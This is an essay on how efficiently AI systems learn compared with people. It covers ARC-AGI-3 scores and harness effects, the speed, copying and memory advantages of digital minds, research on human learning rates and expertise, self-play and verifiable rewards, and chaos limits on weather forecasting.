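A trained model can also learn without further training. If a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt (the text the model receives), the model can work out the pattern and apply it to a new case. Its parameters don't change, so it can use what it has learned only while the examples, or notes about them, stay in the prompt. If only the examples in the prompt count as data, the ratio for such a task can fall to about one. The trillions of training tokens then count as prior knowledge, like the experienced cook's thousands of earlier meals.

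The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, from 2019, test this kind of learning. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People take about 30 seconds on average. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answer straight away still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Progress came with models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

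It is less clear how much of this is learning from a few examples. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the results. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one of its tests, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code of the ARC puzzles. The prompt had mentioned neither the puzzles nor the code. A model that seems to need only three examples may therefore have already seen many similar puzzles.

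### Learning unfamiliar games

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced it as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and assume only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and uses 55 of those, the semi-private set, to test commercial models.

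The score depends on the number of actions. For each level that a model completes, it is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a ceiling of 115%

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so time spent thinking between them does not affect the score. Later levels carry more weight, and a model must complete every level to score 100% for a game. To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level.

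The human baseline for each game comes from ten members of the public who had never seen it before. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among those who completed it. Until April 2026 it used the second-best player's count. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the change was meant to reduce the effect of lucky runs.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. It dropped any game that was too hard for them. A typical person would score much lower than 100%, because unfinished levels count for nothing, slow play lowers the score a lot, and beating the baseline adds very little. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. In *momom2's shortform*,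 a forum post, momom2 complains that the scoring guarantees a high human result and punishes anything below it. The complaint is fair, but early models were so far behind that no reasonable scoring would have made them look good.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
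| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure uses the revised baseline. Under the old one, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.37% for the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No higher verified score for the Standard harness seems to have come out by November 2026.

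### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model the task, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with both harnesses and treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies.

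OpenAI had already studied the effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again from its notes and the record of past moves. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

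With Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

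The higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with human performance, because a human player remembers why they made the last move. A test that made people forget their reasoning after every turn would be a poor measure of how well they learn.

Some harnesses do more than preserve memory, which makes it harder to tell how much of the learning the model did. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a result that ARC Prize hasn't verified. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the team used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. A harness can also work on one game and fail on another. *ARC-AGI-3*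 reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

### Beyond the human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 scores stop at 100%, so they can't show how far a system surpasses people, an objection momom2 also makes. The action counts are more informative. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. It had also selected games that people could manage, so the choice of games can hardly explain Astra's advantage.

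This is probably the best evidence so far that an AI system can learn something new from less experience than a person needs. How much less is uncertain, because the action count includes both learning and execution. Suppose a person spends 20 moves learning how a level works and then finishes it in 40, when 10 would have been enough. A system that also explores for 20 moves but then plans perfectly needs 30 in total, half as many, without having learned any faster. The foundation estimates the fewest moves that a player who already understood a game would need, and comparing Astra's moves with that minimum would help separate learning from execution. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that similar efficiency doesn't show that people and models formed the same concepts or revised the same guesses.

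The minimum number of moves also limits what the test could show about a superintelligence. If a level takes 10 moves even for someone who knows it perfectly, and people take 30, no learner can finish in less than a third of the moves people need. An enormously better learner could therefore get nearly the same result as a slightly better one.

Astra also cost far more per game than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Measured by computation or cost, Astra may still be the less efficient learner, although the price of running such systems tends to fall quickly.

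The games are much tidier than most of what people need to learn. They have fixed rules and a definite goal, and an action in a given situation always has the same effect, which appears at once. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is a human-level general intelligence.

Patel thinks the data gap is especially plain in robotics. He points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for AI. More recently, in November 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5.2 could control robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained for. According to the announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model also beat most specialised systems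 on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include the number of attempts the model needed. If it is accurate, a model can apply much of what it learned elsewhere to robots, and may need far fewer demonstrations than Patel's comparison suggests, even if its original training remains as wasteful as he says.

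## How much do faster thinking, more copies and larger memory help?

A machine that learned no more from each example than a person does could still finish learning sooner, by thinking faster or by running many copies that study at the same time. A larger memory might also let it learn more from each example. Bostrom's 2014 book covers all three in a list of ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list.

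### Faster thinking

Faster thinking shortens the thinking in each round of the time budget, but not the tests. Bostrom starts his case for faster thinking by comparing neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with modern processors, which run at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Because neurons are so slow, the brain can carry out little more than a hundred steps in sequence in under a second. It makes up for this by using huge numbers of neurons at the same time.

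*How smart could a superintelligence get?* on If Anyone Builds It makes the comparison more cautiously. Suppose the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. With a billion operations a second against 100 spikes a second, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a point about what physics allows, not as a description of any existing system. Their estimate leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if that needed many more steps in sequence.

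Today's language models are nowhere near that fast. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post from the time when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, explains why. To produce one token, a model carries out a long series of matrix multiplications, each of which needs the result of the one before. On an older chip, the A100, a multiplication that uses the hardware well takes at least 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 of them in a row:

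200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

The chip goes through 28 million cycles in those 20 milliseconds, and a neuron at Bostrom's top rate could fire four times. The chip can serve many users at once, so its total output is much larger, but each text grows by only 50 tokens a second because every token depends on the earlier ones. The post compares this with a fast typist's one word a second and puts the model's advantage at about 20 times, so nearly all of the ten-million-fold difference in hardware speed is gone. For multiplying large numbers, it puts the computer's advantage at ten billion or more. Both a model and a person with a laptop can use that speed by writing and running a program.

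A commenter who works on AI chips replied that the slowness is mostly an economic choice. The commenter estimated that a network with a separate circuit for every connection could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need some 2,400 times as much hardware as GPT-4 was rumoured to use. The post's author doubted that speed was possible, because signals would take too long to cross so much silicon. Even the commenter thought such speeds would help little in research, where the physical world becomes the limit at much lower speeds.

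Measurements of finished work are roughly in line with the estimate of 20 times. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gave the same tasks to AI agents and human workers. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times faster. This figure excludes the tasks that the agents failed. The speed advantage is larger for reading, because a model can process all the words of an existing text at once. Current models can take in several books in seconds, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter.

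Thinking 8.5 times faster already gives a good part of the benefit possible from speed. In the example with six days of thinking and one day of testing per round, it would cut the project from 700 days to about 170. This makes the project about 4.1 times faster, compared with a maximum of 7 times if thinking took no time at all.

Speed also helps when the learner's own work is what delays the result. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that an agent that finishes a job sooner also finds out sooner how well it did. Observing faster helps less. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), notes that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor. A camera that takes pictures a thousand times as often catches a thousandth of the light in each, so the learner gets hardly any more information about an unchanging scene.

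### More copies

Copies can divide the thinking within a round, and they can merge several rounds into one if the tests don't depend on each other. In the game of finding one number in a million, a single player asks 20 questions one after another. Twenty copies could each ask about a different binary digit of the number and finish in one round. They would still need 20 answers, so the copies save calendar time but are no more sample-efficient.

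Some problems can be divided among many processors or copies, and others can't. Sandberg gives examples from computing. One processor needs about a thousand steps to add up 1,024 numbers, while 512 processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten steps. But nobody can divide up the calculation of how three stars will move under each other's gravity, because each position depends on the one before. However many processors or copies are available, a task takes at least as long as its longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Translating a large program into another programming language is closer to the addition problem. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI translated in under two weeks.

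Copying a skill that one system has already learned is the simplest advantage, and current AI systems have it in full. A hospital that needs 1,000 surgeons has to train each of them for years. A developer who has trained one model can run it on as many chips as are available, and every instance starts with the same skills. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* makes the same point about the labour market, where one successful agent can work in many jobs at once. Copying does not speed up the first system's learning, so a skill that takes two years of trials to acquire still takes that system two years. The difference from people is still large for takeoff speed, because the skill could spread as soon as one system had it.

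Merging what different copies have learned is harder. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their memories from time to time, so that each knows everything the others learned in the past hour. Something like this happens during training. Many copies of a network each process a different piece of the data and calculate a small adjustment to their parameters. The copies then average their adjustments and all apply the average, so they stay identical and have in effect all learned from all of the data. But once the average is reliable, extra copies add little, and the adjustments still have to be made one after another.

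After training, copies mostly stop merging what they learn. Genewein and colleagues describe the usual process as producing models with frozen parameters, and researchers are still trying to add the ability to keep learning from new experience. If one copy spends a day learning its way around a company's software, the other copies don't gain what it learned. It can pass on only text and files, such as notes, programs, proofs, or entries in a shared store that other copies can search. A developer can also train the next model on these records, but then the learning spreads only as often as new models are released.

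Records of someone else's experience can also mislead. Suppose a doctor gave a drug only to patients who looked gravely ill, and they died more often than the others. If the logs omit how the patients looked, a learner may conclude that the drug kills. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that watching another's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. Copies that record their reasons along with their actions would presumably have this problem less than people do. Bostrom points out that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in the same format. Two networks trained separately may represent the same fact quite differently.

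### Why a million copies are not a million researchers

Copies waste effort when they do the same work. Suppose a problem has 1,000 equally promising approaches, of which one works, and each of 1,000 copies picks an approach at random. Many copies will duplicate each other's choices, so together they will try only about 632 approaches. A second thousand copies would add about 230 more. A central planner could avoid this duplication by assigning each copy a different approach. AI systems may well be better at such planning than human organisations, because the planner could communicate with every copy directly. But the planner can assign only the approaches it can list beforehand, and in research the approach that works is often one that nobody has thought of.

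Copies of one model also tend to think of the same things. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If n judges make errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have errors with correlation r, then

variance of their average = variance of one judge × [r + (1 − r)/n]

If the judges' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging their answers divides the variance of the error by the number of judges. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance never falls below half that of a single judge, so a million copies with that correlation would be about as accurate as two independent judges. Researchers got better results from 200 million tokens by averaging several networks, each trained separately. Eight copies of one network would have made identical predictions, so averaging them would not have helped.

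Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues think that today's groups of AI agents benefit mostly from the parallel work. The agents' specialisation is often superficial, because they are the same general model given different instructions. It's an open question whether a group of near-identical agents can achieve more than the combined work of its individual members. Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination.

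Running many copies could make up for a lot of inefficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues note that larger models and other uses of the chips would reduce this number. The trend also may not last a decade.

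### Larger memory

A larger memory could reduce the number of rounds of experiments, because a learner that keeps more in mind can draw more from each result. Bostrom says people can hold about four or five items in working memory at once. Sotala cites Klein's observation that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. If an experiment fails because of how eight causes interact, someone who can think about only three at a time may need several more experiments to find out why.

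Extra memory chips would not necessarily bring this benefit. Sotala notes that differences in working memory between people may come from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. That depends more on how the brain is organised than on how much it stores. Likewise, a language model may accept a whole book as a prompt and overlook the one sentence that matters. But memory can affect how well an AI system learns. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

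Sotala argues from differences between people that a machine with a larger working memory and steadier attention might learn from less data than any person needs. Some people learn faster than others from the same experience, and child prodigies reach an adult professional's level without having had time for an adult's amount of practice. These differences seem to go with working memory, control of attention and long-term memory. In a study he cites of children learning an instrument, those who already played another one learned faster, apparently in part because they could read notes automatically and had their working memory free for the new instrument. Some children made far fewer mistakes on the second run through a piece because they remembered where they had gone wrong on the first. The slower learners either didn't notice their mistakes or had forgotten them by the next attempt.

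He also argues that the benefits of ability don't run out near the top. His evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed more than 5,000 gifted young people in five groups, some of them for decades. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, review its results. Researchers compared the top and bottom quarters of participants who were all within the top 1% in ability:

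| Group | Earned a doctorate | Earned a patent | Tenure at a top-50 US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | 1% | no figure |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | no figure | 19% | no figure |

The last step of Sotala's argument is that the human brain's limits are unrelated to how much there is to gain from being a better learner. The birth canal and the brain's energy consumption limit its size, nerve signals are slow, and a bigger brain has to devote a larger share of its volume to wiring. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if the gains ran out at just the human level of ability.

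### Do people really learn at different speeds?

The figures in the table measure careers, not learning. A doctorate takes years of interest, money and encouragement as well as ability, and a test score at 13 partly measures what a child has already had the chance to learn. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* supports Sotala's finding that there is no level beyond which more ability stops mattering, but it also looks at life outcomes.

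Studies that measure learning more directly have found only small differences in how fast students learn. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed more than a million observations of student work from 27 datasets. After the same lectures and readings, students started at very different levels but improved by similar amounts with each opportunity to practise. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, who all work for the company Carnegie Learning, found strong support for this in another large sample, from educational software, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports the same pattern among chemistry students. Initial scores ranged from 54% to 69% across the middle half of the class, but the students' learning curves were nearly parallel.

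*Learning Rate Differences Exist* argues that the 2023 data do show a sizeable difference. Students at the 75th percentile gained accuracy about 1.5 times as fast as those at the 25th. The ratio is about 2 on a scale that counts a rise from 90% to 95% as a bigger gain than a rise from 50% to 55%. The original method also treats every difference at the start as background knowledge unrelated to learning speed, although a faster learner would have got more out of the lectures. *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited* (Lee, Lichand and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that the estimates depend on how long the practice sequences in the data are. The regularity is therefore less secure than the original title suggests.

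The link with working memory is also uncertain. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* tested how people learn sequences of movements without consciously studying them. In four experiments, nobody was consistently better at it than anyone else, although the participants differed clearly in working memory and processing speed.

These findings may be compatible with Sotala's argument. Good teaching splits a subject into small pieces so that students don't have to keep too much in mind at once. He gives the example of a piano teacher who has a pupil practise the right hand, then the left, then both. Educational software often does this for everyone, which could hide much of the advantage of a good memory. In research, nobody has split the subject up yet, so a large working memory might matter a lot more. That is plausible, but the student data can't confirm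 it.

Even a twofold difference between ordinary students is weak evidence of how far a machine could go. The coincidence argument is good evidence that the ceiling is above human ability, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is much higher. Sotala admits this. He expects sharply diminishing returns at some point and allows that they may have set in long ago, with evolution still favoring the small gains that remained. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough. By Bostrom's figures, a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's. Under the scaling formula for current language models, even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5. A machine with better memory and attention would probably learn complicated tasks from fewer examples than people do, but the human evidence doesn't show whether it would need half as many or a thousandth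 as many.

### Intelligence or accumulated culture?

Comparing a machine with an individual person may be a mistake. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on a 2015 book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, argues that humans owe their success to imitation. People copy what others have worked out and sometimes add a little, whereas other clever species lose most of what an individual learns when it dies. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit lived, because they didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes. Romans did sums with clumsy numerals for centuries, and no Roman genius invented the ones used today. Einstein could draw on Maxwell's equations and the geometry of curved spaces, which others had already worked out.

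On this view, extra intelligence has diminishing returns, and extra data helps much more. The essay illustrates this with a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. It treats Go as an exception, because a program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself. For anything new in the real world, a superintelligence would have to try things and fail, as people do.

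The history is a good reason not to treat human achievements as the work of single brains. But the essay goes too far in concluding that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none". Chimpanzees raised in human homes hear the same speech and see the same tools as a child would, but they don't grow up to do arithmetic. Absorbing a culture takes a particular kind of learner, and the essay itself says that evolution adapted human brains to it. Humans are vastly better at learning from others than their nearest relatives are, and their brains are about three and a half times as large.

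The cultural argument also supports the case for fast machine learning in one respect. If most human ability comes from sharing discoveries, then copies that can share them more easily have an important advantage, even if no single copy is cleverer than a person. A language model's training data already includes much of written human culture. Genewein and colleagues point out that people have to compress what they know into speech and writing, which others then have to interpret, and they think a culture of machines without this bottleneck could eventually develop much faster.

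The fifty years of papers would be valuable mainly because other people had already done the work in them. A large population of fast copies might write the mathematical papers in far less than fifty years. But many of the other papers would report on trials and experiments, and the copies would have to wait for those results, as humans would.

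## Which tasks can be learned well at all?

Experience makes people much better at some jobs and hardly any better at others. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions for which researchers broadly agreed on how well practitioners perform, and Sotala reprints the list. Weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges perform well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. Court judges are presumably no less intelligent than livestock judges, so the difference in performance is probably due to the work itself.

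Shanteau's explanation was largely about feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day, applies the same criteria and soon finds out whether the forecast was right. If it was wrong, the forecaster can recheck the data with formal tools to look for the mistake. An intelligence analyst may face a different kind of question every week and never learn many of the answers. Questions about other societies are also more subjective than questions about rainfall, so analysts may disagree about whether a judgement was good even after the facts are known.

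Many of the successful professions judge things, and most of the unsuccessful ones judge people. Insurance analysts are among the successful ones although they predict deaths and accidents, but they need to predict only how many people in a large group will die or have an accident, which is far easier than predicting which ones will.

In 2009 Kahneman and Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often right. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the field provides reliable cues, which they called validity, and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. They considered validity fairly high in medicine and practically absent in predicting the prices of individual stocks.

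A field can have high validity and still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein's examples are poker and warfare, where good moves raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each of 10,000 one-dollar bets can expect to end up $400 ahead, give or take about $100. The skill is slow to learn even though it is profitable, because it takes nearly 5,000 bets to reliably tell such a player from one with no edge.

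Sotala also cites a 2014 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald. They found that practice contributed more to people's performance in more predictable activities, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

It's harder to draw a conclusion when experts fail. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-range political forecasts for many years and found them no more accurate than those of newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible, and asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But long-range forecasters also get very little feedback, so by Kahneman and Klein's own conditions they would do badly even if the field were fairly predictable. The reason experts fail matters for a machine, because better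 records could give it feedback that people never had, but feedback can't help if there are no cues to learn.

### Where a machine can practise

Go meets the conditions about as well as any task could. The rules determine exactly what each move does and who has won, a computer can play as many games as it has time for, and every game has a clear result. AlphaZero, from 2017, learned by repeating a loop:

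1. A neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search procedure tries out sequences of promising moves, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first estimate.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search chose and to the actual result.

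The improved network then guides the next games. This method, called self-play, gives the program an opponent that is always as strong as it is. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. Each game took so little time that the program could waste most of what it observed and still have time to learn.

Mathematics and programming have no opponent, but a program can often check an answer easily by comparing it with the known solution, running code against a set of tests, or checking a formal proof line by line. Researchers call a training signal based on such checks a verifiable reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using these rewards to train a language model that had so far learned only to predict text. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, a program marked them, and training made the better attempts more likely and the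 worse ones less likely. The model was given no worked solutions during this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

A model can learn from a checker only if some of its attempts succeed. If it writes 16 attempts and each has a 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right 81% of the time, giving training something to reinforce. If the chance is one in a thousand, fewer than 2% of such groups will contain a correct attempt. The model therefore needs good prior knowledge and a supply of problems at the right level of difficulty. Self-play supplies these problems automatically, since the opponent improves along with the player.

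Checks can also miss what matters. Software can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, and no program can check whether a new mathematical definition is worth studying. So even in mathematics and programming, some skills have much better feedback than others.

Slow feedback is less of a handicap for a machine than for a person. A parole officer who hears after three years that someone has reoffended has probably forgotten what made that person seem safe. A computer can store the details of every case and match them with the outcome years later. But each new outcome still takes three years to arrive, and nobody finds out how the prisoners who stayed in prison would have behaved if released.

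### Learning from records

A learner doesn't have to wait for outcomes that have already been recorded. It can take a record of past events, hide what happened next, predict it, and check the prediction immediately, even if the events took decades. Language models learn from text in this way, with the next token as the hidden outcome.

AI weather models do the same with the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The training data are about 40 years of reanalysis, which combines past observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. A network receives the state at one moment, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and is trained to reduce the difference between its prediction and the reanalysis. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own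 prediction as the next starting point. Forty years contain only about 58,000 six-hour steps, yet the resulting models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

Earlier researchers had good reasons to think this couldn't work. They imagined a forecaster who searches the past for a day almost identical to today and predicts that the same weather will follow. The atmosphere has so many possible states that a close match hardly ever occurs, and one estimate put the records needed at 10^30 years. A neural network instead learns a rule for how weather changes over the next few hours, and it can apply what it learned from events in one region to similar events in another, so it doesn't need a match for the whole atmosphere. The estimate may have been right for matching past days, but it was more than 10^28 times what neural networks needed.

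Records can't fully replace experiments. They contain only what happened, so rare events are scarce in them. Forty years of a river's records will include about four once-a-decade floods. AI weather models do poorly on extremes beyond anything in their training data. Records of people's decisions can also mislead, as with the drug that doctors gave only to the sickest patients. And predicting the next entry teaches a learner something only if the earlier entries contain clues to it. A network trained on a century of fair lottery draws could learn only that all the numbers are equally likely.

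### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Some systems follow exact rules, as Go does, and still become as unpredictable as a lottery after a while. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so every forecast begins with some error and becomes useless once that error has grown too large:

prediction horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

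Here ln is the natural logarithm, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of 3 °C, knows today's temperatures to within 0.1 °C, and errors double every 2 days. Then λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day, and the forecast is useful for about 10 days. Each 1,000-fold improvement in the precision of the measurements would add only about 20 days.

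Errors grow much faster in some systems than in others. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. An error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Someone who knew the position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict only three or four bounces. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but small errors take about 5 million years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Astronomers can therefore be on Shanteau's list of successes even though these orbits are chaotic.

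| Improvement in the first measurement | Extra time for weather, if errors double every 2 days | Extra bounces in pinball | Extra time for the inner planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 days | 1.4 | 12 million years |
| 1,000 times | 20 days | 4.3 | 35 million years |
| 1 million times | 40 days | 8.6 | 69 million years |

For the weather, even this formula may overstate how far ahead we can predict. It assumes that small errors grow at the same rate as large ones, but small errors in the atmosphere seem to grow faster. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), this faster growth seems to make prediction impossible beyond a fixed horizon, however small the initial uncertainty.

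A simple sum shows how that could happen. Suppose an error in the largest weather patterns ruins a forecast in 7 days. An error in patterns half as large takes 3.5 days to reach the largest ones, an error in patterns a quarter as large takes another 1.75 days, and so on. A forecaster who eliminates errors at ever smaller scales gets 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never passes 14. Physics-based simulations behave somewhat like this. According to Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tiny disturbances grow quickly where air rises and moisture condenses, then spread to larger scales, affecting even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

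### Is two weeks really the limit?

The two-week figure comes from a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. In later simulations, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. AI models allow another kind of test, because a computer can calculate how each number in the starting state affects the forecast.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this to look for starting states that would let an existing model, GraphCast, forecast much further ahead. They began with the reanalysis for a given date, ran a forecast and compared it with the weather that followed. Then they changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted states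 reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a set of 61 forecasts, GraphCast predicted large-scale pressure patterns with useful accuracy for 27.5 days and with some skill for 33.

Vonich and Hakim could find these starting states only because they already knew the weather the forecasts had to match. They present the result as proof that such states exist and leave open whether anyone could identify them in time for a real forecast. Each starting state also contains millions of adjustable numbers, so the adjustments may partly cancel GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

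Their later experiments make this explanation more likely. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) made a small correction to GraphCast's parameters instead of adjusting the starting state. Over ten days the error fell by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. They then allowed both kinds of change, but accepted a new starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Under this rule, the adjusted starting states on their own reduced the error in GraphCast's pressure forecasts by 31% instead of 79%, and in Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%.

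Much of the original improvement therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reflects a longer forecasting limit in the atmosphere itself, because they can't separate real improvement from overfitting. About two weeks still seems a reasonable estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather.

AI weather models also lack the butterfly effect, in the sense that tiny errors in them grow no faster than larger ones. Models that produce a range of possible forecasts may not solve this. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a study suggesting that one such model, GenCast, underestimates error growth at very small and very large scales. In their first paper, Vonich and Hakim suggest that the AI models may be right and that small-scale errors affect large weather patterns only weakly.

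Hassanzadeh and colleagues point instead to what the training data leave out. They used a mathematical test system that has the butterfly effect, with 8 slow variables interacting with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables well but did not reproduce the effect. Networks of the same design trained on the full data showed something like the effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather has a similar trade-off. Its forecasts are skilful for 9.3 days when it moves forward 24 hours at a time, but for only 2 days when it moves one hour at a time. A model can evidently fail to reproduce the butterfly effect in a system that has it, so the effect's absence from AI weather models is weak evidence about whether the atmosphere has it.

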